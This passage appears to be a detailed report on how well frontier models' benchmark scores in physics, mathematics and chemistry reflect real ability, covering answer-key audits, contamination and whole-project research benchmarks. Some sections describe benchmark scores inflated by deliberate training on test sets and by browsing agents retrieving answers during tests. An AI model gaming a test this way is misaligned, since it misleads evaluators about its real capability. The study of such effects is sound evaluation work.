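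The exclusions matter most on HLE-Physics, where the original score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If the 86 excluded questions had all earned nothing, removing them would raise the score to 82% on the remaining 116, slightly above the corrected score of 78.7%. The exclusions alone could therefore account for the entire rise, so the corrected score is only as reliable as the decisions to exclude those questions. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved an excluded question correctly but disagreed with a faulty answer key, so the excluded questions are not simply the ones it found too hard.

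Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected cases on these four benchmarks and disagreed about 56, which a third reviewer settled. Most of the disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, with neither reviewer blaming the model. In 22 cases, however, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, and 13 of those were in HLE-Physics. If the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 13, HLE-Physics would have kept up to 129 questions and the score could have been as low as 71%. The reviewers, who were doctoral students, also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have biased both toward the same conclusion.

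CMT-Benchmark offers a cleaner comparison because experts checked all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had done, and the same grader marked the answers before and after the repairs. Specialists had written the questions, but the experts still found defects in 30 and repaired all but one of those. The rise in the model's score from 61.0% to 87.2% therefore comes from better questions and answer keys.

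CritPt shows the most striking change among the specialist benchmarks, but its answer key is the least reliable. Its official reference solutions are not public, so the auditors derived their own. Only one auditor, who was allowed to use AI tools, checked each challenge, and an auditor who made the same mistake as the model would have marked the model's answer correct. The audit also covered only 56 of the 70 challenges because it lacked specialists in the other subfields.

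Neither the repairs nor the selection can explain most of the change, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before anyone reworded a question, so the repairs and two exclusions added only about five points. Even if it had failed all of the other 14 challenges, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the published figure. The remaining possible explanations are the marking, the reference answers and perhaps the tools available to the model. Artificial Analysis doesn't report verdicts on individual challenges, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

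Some independent support comes from Anthropic, which obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Ansari and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts on Anthropic's corrected version. The two efforts used different models, questions and judges, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but they produced nearly the same results. The corrected problems were still hard for Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model working without tools, which scored 28.2% on the Yale version of CritPt.

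### What the remaining errors have in common

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 45 of the 462 remaining questions in at least three of four attempts. The model often had the knowledge it needed. In one HLE question about vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory, it found the correct symmetry factors of 48, 16 and 128 every time. It was supposed to add them, but it added their reciprocals instead. Such calculations normally use the reciprocals, so the model seems to have answered the more usual question. In all four attempts at a problem about light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength that the problem explicitly ruled out.

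The model made other mistakes by overlooking a case that the question allowed. It accepted a claim that a material is superconducting, although the question permitted a limit in which electrons cannot hop between sites and no current can flow. On a CritPt challenge, it treated some parameters as real numbers when they could also be complex, so it missed contributions that can reverse the sign of the result.

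The model also applied sound results where their conditions did not hold. A projectile's fragments have a common centre of mass at any one instant, but the model applied that principle to their landing positions, even though the fragments could land at different times. In another problem, the model copied a minus sign from a published paper on a related quantity in three attempts. A careful colleague would probably catch most of these errors on a second reading. Working alone, the model would have to catch them itself, but it repeated several of them in every attempt.

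### Audits in mathematics and chemistry

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also had many errors. In 2026 Epoch AI changed 42% of its problems, far more than earlier estimates had suggested. A second review of a random sample had led Epoch AI to expect errors in about one problem in twenty, and in October 2025 it was still citing an original estimate of 7%. Peer review by mathematicians had evidently missed most of the errors, which is understandable when checking a single problem can take days. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same.

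The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers every subject in HLE. It combined expert reviews with repeated attempts by several models, and accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. On average, the tested models gained 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and 30 to 40 on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's overall score, for instance, rose from 33.4% to 43.3%.

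The faults differed by subject. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 36.8% had a wrong answer in the key. In chemistry, about two thirds of the answers in this group were valid, and many defects in the questions were notation errors. In physics, the reviewers usually could not decide. Scores on the repaired questions rose less in chemistry than in physics. Because disagreement with the models helped to flag suspect keys, the method was less likely to catch a key containing a mistake that the models also tended to make.

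An earlier check covered only HLE's chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for science, compared the answers with published research and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify it fully. The benchmark's makers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%. Either error rate would seriously distort a comparison between models scoring 85% and 90%.

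Some benchmarks have good answer keys. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark on explaining chemical behavior, eight chemists answered 600 questions before seeing the evidence in the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, but the official answer was their most popular choice on 99.7% of the questions, and at least five of the eight chose it on 94.0%. If another option had been equally valid, the chemists who missed the official answer should have converged on it. GPT-5.4's mistakes on this benchmark also look more like real ones, because its attribution errors fell mainly on questions that most of the chemists had answered correctly.

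### Contamination and training towards a test

Faulty answer keys mostly make models look worse than they are, whereas contamination makes them look better. Experiments with small models show most clearly how this happens. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Contamination raised scores, but rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought performance back down to that of an uncontaminated model, so the models had memorised answers and learned no transferable mathematics. The largest had only 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a frontier model, which might generalise more from the same exposure.

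*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how much deliberate training on the test can raise a model's scores. The baseline, a model with seven billion parameters trained further on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5%. A second version, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. It scored 40.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with the baseline's 21.7%, but did no better than the baseline on another contest. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, scored 60.0% on the same AIME, and outperformed the second version on most of the tests.

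The measured inflation is usually smaller in models that companies have released. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which some models did up to 8% worse on new problems written to match GSM8K than on GSM8K itself. Those models are now old, and current ones might gain less from memorising questions they can solve anyway.

An agent with a browser can also find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, traced this through agents' search records, mainly on medical benchmarks. On HLE's biology and chemistry questions, they estimated that it inflated scores by up to 4%. For three of 149 sampled HLE questions, an agent retrieved a page that explicitly gave the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a blocklist for HLE to guard against this.

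For frontier models in mathematics, the best check on whether access to a benchmark's problems raises scores is still FrontierMath's Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did better there on the problems held back from OpenAI than on the rest, as two earlier models had. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems that OpenAI had and 50% of those held back, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI also found that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were held back. All three results come from the same small set of problems, and the ones held back may be easier. There could still be a modest benefit from access, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these results.

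Searching can also produce a correct answer by a route the question writer did not foresee. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that removed much of the intended work. Epoch AI reports that the problem's author had not known of the preprint. The problem was therefore easier than its rating suggested, but this isn't contamination, because looking up the literature is part of mathematics.

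The faulty keys provide some evidence against memorisation. HLE's answers are public, and a model that had memorised them would have reproduced their mistakes. On the 86 defective HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to match the key in five attempts. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that several models had given the right answer to a public FrontierMath problem as written, even though its statement contained an error. Both cases show models working from the question they were given, but neither rules out memorisation on other questions, particularly those from old textbooks.

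### How near to expert level

In physics, the Yale corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 26 to 55 points on the three specialist benchmarks. Measured contamination effects are mostly below 11 points, and the largest come from small models that researchers contaminated on purpose. The original physics scores were therefore far too low, even after a generous deduction for contamination.

Nobody has given the corrected physics questions to a separate group of physicists under test conditions, so the auditors are the closest thing to a human baseline. On CritPt, a specialist in the relevant subfield worked out each answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the specialist in 87.5% of its attempts. This is a demanding standard because it compares one model with a panel of specialists, each working in their own subfield without a strict time limit. A single physicist would probably score well below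 the panel on questions outside their own subfield. One of the ChemExplain chemists scored 94.1% within his own domain, while all eight averaged 73.3% across the whole set.

On well-posed problems with one answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was close to a specialist working within a subfield, and very likely ahead of any one physicist across the whole range. It was less dependable than the specialist, since about one attempt in eight on CritPt failed. The result also depends on the problems being well-posed, and experts first had to find and fill gaps in more than half of CMT-Benchmark's questions. Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of scaffolds that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics, and as of September 2026 had not fully solved any of the problems.

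## Arguments that test competence does or does not carry over to research

GPT-based agents have progressed more slowly on open problems in physics than in mathematics, which suggests that test competence carries over to research better in some fields than in others. Several theories of what research requires would explain this difference and predict where the gap between test performance and research ability should be wide or narrow.

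The most detailed sceptical case is *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026). They accept that AI systems already work as "co-scientists", doing some of a project's tasks while people do others, such as specifying the problem or interpreting the results. They deny that current agents can run the whole research cycle in the natural sciences, or that larger models and better scaffolds would be enough to change this. They do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, because a proof assistant can check an agent's proof within seconds.

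Their running example is the search for a solid battery electrolyte, a material that carries lithium ions between the electrodes in place of the usual liquid. It must conduct ions well, stay stable in contact with the electrodes, and be possible to manufacture. No single, easily computed number captures all three requirements.

### Choosing the problem

Bisht and colleagues first argue that AI pulls research towards whatever is easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what it can, disregards the rest and eventually acts as if the rest did not exist. In electrolyte research, the easily measured property is ionic conductivity. MatterGen, a model that generates candidate inorganic materials, can optimise for any property its users specify, but the users must first judge whether conductivity, stability or manufacturing currently limits batteries.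 Bisht and colleagues also cite evidence that AI use narrows the range of topics scientists study.

This describes how people use AI more than what the models can do. A frontier model can read the battery literature and argue that interfaces deserve more attention than conductivity, without anyone giving it a number to maximise. Bisht and colleagues do not test whether its judgement would be any good. If their argument is right, agents given only a broad goal will tend to pick subproblems that have a convenient measure, even where specialists think something else matters more.

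### What published papers leave out

Much of what researchers know never appears in print. Some of this is tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people acquire by doing the work and can only partly put into words. An electrolyte researcher may know, for instance, that a published recipe tends to produce unwanted extra phases, or that an impressive conductivity figure came from the shape of the sample. Researchers also have failure knowledge, which is knowledge of what people tried and gave up. Several groups may have dropped the same family of materials without publishing a negative result, so a model trained on the literature could recommend those materials again.

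There is good evidence that failed experiments are informative. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting conditions for making new compounds. By contrast, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues could not train a useful predictor on published data for any of four reaction types, even with between 37,000 and 190,000 reactions for each.

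However, these results also suggest that the gap can be closed. Raccuglia and colleagues drew their failed experiments from a single laboratory. Toniato and colleagues started with a model that predicted 52.9% of a family of reactions correctly. Further training on 22 successful reactions raised its accuracy to 54.9%. Adding 748 artificial failures and using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, the failures no longer gave an advantage. Bisht and colleagues conclude that developers need new kinds of data, including annotated videos of laboratory work. An agent that runs its own experiments would also accumulate failures, although slowly if each experiment takes a week.

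Bisht and colleagues add that a model trained on the consensus will tend to dismiss results that contradict it. In 1982 Daniel Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible, and they think a statistical model would probably have discarded it. But many human experts were hostile to the finding for years, so models may share this weakness with people. Shechtman persisted and eventually won a Nobel Prize, and the relevant question is whether an agent would also keep investigating such a result.

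### Missing feedback from experiments

Most scientific benchmarks reward one correct prediction, whereas an investigation consists of many questions that depend on earlier answers. If an electrolyte conducts far worse in the laboratory than in a simulation, a researcher may learn that the simulation left out resistance at the boundaries between grains. An agent that only maximises agreement with the simulation might drop the material without learning anything. Even the measurement needs interpretation, because the electrical response mixes effects from the bulk material, the grain boundaries and the contacts.

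Bisht and colleagues cite GNoME, Google DeepMind's search for new crystals, as an example of the gap between prediction and experiment. GNoME predicted 2.2 million structures, and by the time of publication other researchers had independently made 736 of them. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so these figures don't give a success rate. A later, more damaging review by Cheetham and Seshadri judged the proposals on novelty, feasibility of synthesis and usefulness, and found that the overwhelming majority failed at least one criterion. If the argument is right, agents should do noticeably worse when a project moves from the computer to the laboratory, even with the same model and the same goal.

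### Do models converge on the same hypotheses?

The remaining argument, from Bisht and colleagues, is that preference training favours familiar ideas. In this training, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues showing that it reduces the variety of a model's outputs. In the battery example, models might keep suggesting LLZO and NASICON, two families of electrolyte that dominate the literature.

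To look for such convergence, they gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. In the other, it read the full paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model did each task ten times per paper, for a total of 24,480 hypotheses.

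A separate model turned every hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compared pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the averages.

| Hypotheses compared | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, same model and paper | 0.86 | 0.88 |
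| Recovered, models from different companies, same paper | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| New, same model and paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New, models from different companies, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Hypotheses from different companies' models were therefore almost as similar to each other as hypotheses from a single model. The researchers also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For ten hypotheses, the score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of their similarity matrix, each divided by ten. Ten identical hypotheses score 1 and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. On the biology papers, the corresponding scores were 2.6 and 3.1. For comparison, ten hypotheses about ten different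 materials papers scored only 6.5.

The experiment is good evidence that asking several companies' models produces little more variety than asking one model repeatedly. It doesn't show that the models are narrower than scientists, because no scientists did the task. The prompt asked for a hypothesis grounded in a gap or open question that the paper identified, and papers often list their own open questions, so ten biologists given the same instructions might well have written similar hypotheses. The experiment also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't identify the cause of the similarity. Most of the models ran at low or default reasoning settings.

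Two larger comparisons that include human ideas reach different conclusions. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the central puzzle from each of a set of recent preprints, mainly in biology and medicine, and had 26 models propose hypotheses for it. Hypotheses from models that answer without a separate reasoning phase clustered together. Those from reasoning models were more spread out, and their diversity did not differ significantly from that of the human researchers' hypotheses.

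In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found that models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work far more often than human ideas did. They took 11,683 published ideas from machine learning and natural science, identified a few earlier papers that could have led to each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same papers. That need was the starting point for 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Extended reasoning raised the share in both models they tested it on, from 49.7% to 71.1% in the small model Qwen3-8B.

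Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses lie in meaning, while Chen and colleagues sorted ideas by type, and ideas on different subjects can all be of the type "combine A with B". Chen and colleagues also compared the output of one model with the work of thousands of research teams, and a single scientist would probably look narrow by that standard too. Still, all nine models skewed in the same direction, so pooling them would not restore the human mix of types. The results suggest that reasoning models can produce varied hypotheses but have a habitual way of arriving at them.

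Bao and colleagues found that every model was far less likely than scientists to predict that an expected effect would be absent, though scientists did so in only 0.8% of papers. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had made such a prediction, none of the models did. Versions without preference training were not consistently better, which suggests that the shortage of negative results in the published record may contribute more to this gap than raters' preferences.

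King recommends building diversity into AI systems by giving them different data, assumptions and search methods. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers AI systems' current lack of diversity a severe limitation, and remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because developers can reshape models much more easily than people.

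### Errors over a long project

Another sceptical argument needs no claims about creativity. Suppose a project has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

pⁿ.

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 0.97³⁰, or 40%, chance of completing a 30-step project without error. An agent that scores 97% on single questions could therefore still fail most such projects. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 3% to 0.6% per step, and the chance of success rises to 0.994³⁰, or 83%.

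Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue for optimism. The length of project that an agent completes with probability *s* is

H = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. On a test of single questions, the same improvement would add less than one percentage point to the score and would look like saturation.

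The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in the half of its projects that suit it and gets 94% of the steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 97%, but it completes 58% of 30-step projects instead of the 40% expected if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes something like this pattern. Runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. The survey treats independent errors as a useful null model, not an established law.

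Dependence between errors can also lower a project's chance of success. If a second review independently caught 80% of the errors that the first one missed, the 30-step project would succeed 96% of the time. But a reviewer with the same blind spots as the agent may catch none of those errors, which would leave the success rate at 83%. This is a concern for models that repeat a mistake in every attempt, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some physics questions.

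Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up words in a list that gave each word a number, and to keep a running total. Planting wrong totals in the earlier record made the models less accurate on later steps, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four. These steps are very simple, though, and each has a definite right answer.

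Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors in more realistic work by having Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In a separate example, an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Agents can therefore fail to correct an error even when they have evidence against it, but because the sample contained only failed runs, it cannot be used to estimate how often agents catch their errors in general.

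Wang and colleagues also describe a simple model in which a run can recover from errors. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% if a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The rates are invented, but the model illustrates why an agent's ability to notice and undo mistakes can matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

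A research project can also succeed when some of its steps fail. Scientists expect many experiments to fail, and a failed experiment does no harm if they recognise it as one. The argument that every step must succeed therefore applies best to errors nobody notices, such as a wrong unit or an unsuitable control. It predicts that longer projects will fail more often than results on single questions suggest, and that agents will do much better where something outside them reliably exposes mistakes.

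### Bottlenecks

Even an agent that makes no mistakes may not speed up a project much. Suppose AI can speed up a share *f* of the project's time by a factor of *s*, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1−f) + f/s, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1−f) + f/s).

If AI does 40% of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project runs 1.56 times as fast. Doing that 40% instantly would raise the figure only to 1.67. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to aviation and guesses that AI could address 30% of the bottlenecks, which would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to the share of work that is new enough to need human thought. If that share is a fifth, no number of agents can make the work more than five times as fast.

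Leaders of AI companies expect far more. According to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. For a single project, the formula allows a tenfold speed-up only if AI can speed up tasks that take more than 90% of the project's time.

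AI may be able to speed up much of the work in biology. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed reported speed-ups and concluded that future systems might do cognitive tasks up to 100 times as fast and physical tasks up to 25 times as fast. At those speeds, a project that was half cognitive and half physical work would go 40 times as fast. But if the original time were 50% cognitive work, 40% physical work and 10% waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond, and the waiting could not be shortened, the project would go only about 8 times as fast. The eight senior researchers they interviewed doubted that AI would greatly accelerate experimental design and execution, though they found this plausible for writing and reviewing papers.

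The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to chip design, points out that real workflows are not serial, and a laboratory can test a hundred samples at once. Trammell argues that parallel work helps only as far as people or agents can divide the work usefully. In his example, a factory that wants to double its productivity needs several rounds of changes and tests, each depending on the last, however many engineers it has. He also notes that AI agents can share code and records far more easily than people can, so they may need much less coordination.

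Bottlenecks can slow research without making an agent less autonomous. An agent that independently planned a five-year corrosion test would still need five years to finish it. A small measured speed-up is therefore weak evidence that people had to direct the work. Bottlenecks do matter for autonomy when the slow part is human decisions. They also limit how many rounds of feedback an agent can learn from.

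### How cheap checking turns attempts into discoveries

The strongest argument for carry-over is that an agent does not need to be right every time if it can tell when it is right. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to solve. He considers this one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works in a general way. Developers can use a reliable check to reward good attempts during training, and an agent, once trained, can use it to pick its best attempt.

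Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of *m* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵐ, which is 2% for 20 attempts and 95% for 3,000. If each check costs one cent, 3,000 checks cost $30. If each check is a $1,000 laboratory test, they cost $3 million. *NOVA* (2026) derives the general result that when checking costs much more than generating ideas, the capacity to check limits the rate of discovery, and making ideas cheaper hardly helps. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that automated idea generation will then only move the backlog to laboratory testing.

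The check must also be accurate. Three thousand attempts at this success rate contain about three good ones. If the check wrongly passes 1% of the rest, it will also accept about 30 bad ones, so only about one in eleven accepted results will be correct. Proof assistants almost never accept a bad result, but quick laboratory assays easily can.

Stricter checking does not necessarily produce better discoveries. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which language models proposed rules and programs screened them. Stricter screening did not make the selected rules perform better on new data. A later analysis suggested that the mix of models proposing rules mattered more, which would make sense because a filter can only choose among the ideas it receives. The researchers have registered a new experiment to test whether it does.

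Test competence can partly make up for expensive checks. If better reasoning raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 10%, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, and many projects can afford 20 laboratory tests. This argument depends on whether skill at closed questions raises the success rate of research ideas, or only of answers to questions that someone else has posed.

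### Is the ability general?

Optimists can argue that test competence carries over to research because reasoning is a general skill. Working out a consequence, noticing a contradiction and checking a special case are useful in every science. Results on reasoning models lend this some support. Reasoning made models more resistant to their own earlier mistakes in Sinha's addition tasks, and Bao and colleagues found more varied hypotheses in models that reason. Bisht and colleagues, however, argue that no amount of reasoning recovers facts that nobody wrote down. This objection is strong for undocumented synthesis conditions but weaker for choosing a control or spotting an implausible result, which can often be done by reasoning from published knowledge.

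Simulators and robots could answer the objection about missing feedback. Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend training models in simulations of molecules and physical systems, which return results quickly and can record failures as well as successes. In their battery example, though, a simulation may omit grain boundaries or the growth of lithium filaments, and an agent can learn to perform very well in an inaccurate simulation. Robots avoid that problem because they test real materials. Brodsky's *The scientific sprint*, an article for IBM, describes Lila Sciences' ambition to build autonomous laboratories that generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results with minimal human intervention. But a robot still has to wait for a reaction to finish, and its builders decide which materials and instruments it can use.

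Another argument is that AI has repeatedly overcome earlier limits. FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, went from almost unsolved to saturated in little more than a year. In June 2025, RAND's commentary reported no example of a language model producing a new conceptual discovery and doubted that an indisputable one would come soon, though it expected pure mathematics to come first, since a computer can verify a proof. Sceptics who name a specific task that AI cannot do should therefore expect their claim to become outdated. However, the limits that AI overcame fastest mostly involved tasks with quick, definite checks, so they are weaker evidence about tasks without such checks. Bisht and colleagues similarly point out that before AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, people had already stated the problem precisely and agreed on how to judge success.

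### Where carry-over should be strongest

The two sides disagree about how far AI will get, but they largely agree that test competence should carry over most where checking results is quick and easy, and least where it is slow and physical. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics and program search, where generating and scoring many candidates has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that generating ideas is the main difficulty where an exact check is easy to run, whereas elsewhere the hard part is establishing that an idea is correct, new and worth pursuing.

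AI research should therefore advance first in formal proofs and programs with a measurable score. Machine learning research should come next, because experiments often take hours and need no laboratory, although their results can be noisy. Optimising a material in an automated laboratory should be harder, and developing a battery that lasts ten years harder still. Theoretical physics needs little equipment, but many of its arguments have no verifier, which may be why agents made less progress there than in mathematics. Research also requires judging whether a theorem is interesting, and a proof assistant only checks whether its proof is correct.

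If Bisht and colleagues are right, newer models will keep scoring higher on tests but remain poor at autonomous work in the slow sciences until developers change what the models learn from. If ability is general, each generation should need fewer attempts and less human correction in those sciences, even without new kinds of training data. A model that chose good electrolytes in fewer laboratory tests than its predecessor, using the same equipment and published literature, would be evidence that ability is general.

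## Benchmarks of whole research projects

In 2026, several teams built tests that require agents to take a project from a goal to a finished paper. If agents are weak on long projects without quick checks, these tests should show it. On the most thorough one in physics, the best agent succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts. On another, average scores roughly halved when the agents were not told how to do the work. None of these tests has a success rate for human researchers under the same limits, so it is hard to say how far the agents are from expert level.

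### What FrontierPhysics asks of an agent

FrontierPhysics, which You and colleagues released in November 2026, consists of 56 tasks. Forty-two physicists wrote them from their own research, in areas ranging from astrophysics to fluid dynamics. Each original project had to have taken at least two weeks of work. The contributors reported more than 8,000 hours in total, an average of over 140 hours per task. An agent has up to ten hours for each task.

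The opening instruction states the goal and may suggest questions to explore, but does not specify a method. The agent has to search the literature, choose an approach, and write and run the code before submitting its numerical results and manuscript.

In one task, the agent has to find the laser setting at which a long row of strontium atoms changes from a disordered state to a regular alternating pattern. It can take measurements on a simulated device that holds at most three atoms. It must use these measurements to build a model, simulate rows of up to about 30 atoms, and extrapolate to longer ones. The usual simplified model isn't accurate enough, so the agent has to derive a correction.

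The ends of the chain cause another difficulty. Let σ measure how strongly the middle of a chain of L atoms follows the pattern. The rule for the interior of a large system is that, at the transition, L^(1/8) × σ is the same for every length. For a chain with open ends, the quantity that stays the same is

σ / sin(π/(L+2))^(1/8).

The two rules agree for very long chains but differ slightly for short ones. The ratio of σ for 7 atoms to σ for 11 atoms should be about 1.058 under the first rule and 1.046 under the second, and one of the numerical tests covers this rescaling. GPT-6 Astra failed the task in all three attempts. It took more measurements than would be practical in a real laboratory, skipped the calibration of the device and mishandled the open ends of the chain.

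To pass, a rollout must have correct numbers and meet every essential criterion, but it can do badly on the weighted criteria. For example, a rollout with marks of 2, 1 and 0 on criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2 still passes, with a score of 65. A failed rollout scores zero.

### Pass rates

You et al. ran each of 22 models three times on every task, for 168 rollouts per model. The table shows some of their results, with each model at its highest reasoning setting.

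| Model | Passed numerical tests | Passed whole task | Tasks passed at least once (of 56) | Tasks passed all three times | Mean cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 25 | 8 | $27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 17 | 9 | $27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 17 | 6 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 12 | 3 | $33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 10 | 1 | $9 |
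| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 7 | 2 | $10 |

With only 56 tasks, the difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 18% to 37%. Across repeated attempts, it passed 25 tasks at least once but only 8 every time, so a researcher with no reference answers would have to work out which of the three papers to believe.

For each of the two leading models, about 40% of rollouts with correct numbers still failed an essential criterion. On a task about glasses, for example, GPT-6 Astra passed every numerical test but left out a comparison the instructions asked for. On a task about quantum cryptography, it got the numbers right, but its papers didn't explain what the results meant for security. A supervisor would normally return such a draft with comments, and the agent might well fix it, but FrontierPhysics doesn't allow a second draft.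 The numerical pass rate may therefore be a better guide to what an agent can do under light supervision, while the overall pass rate may be a better guide to what it can do alone.

The manuscripts that passed scored well on the rubric. Claude Opus 5.5's average score over all rollouts was 26.0, almost as high as its pass rate, so its successful rollouts must have averaged about 95 out of 100.

The ten-hour limit rarely stopped the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 took 2.4 hours on average and finished 95% of its rollouts within about 5.5 hours. In most failures, it submitted work that it could have kept checking.

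You and colleagues did not have physicists attempt the tasks under the same limits. Someone new to the problems would probably fail most of the tasks in ten hours, given how long the original projects took, so a pass rate of 27% does not mean that the agent is a quarter as good as an expert. The closest they came to a human comparison was a check of the rubrics, in which the AI reviewer graded the contributors' own papers or reports for 33 tasks. These scored 96.2% on average, but the contributors had written the criteria with that research in mind, and the check left out the numerical tests. Even so, the contributors' material failed an essential criterion on three tasks.

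The results do not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Pass rates have risen quickly, from 7.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.2% for GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may score considerably higher than 27%.

### Why GPT-6 Astra failed

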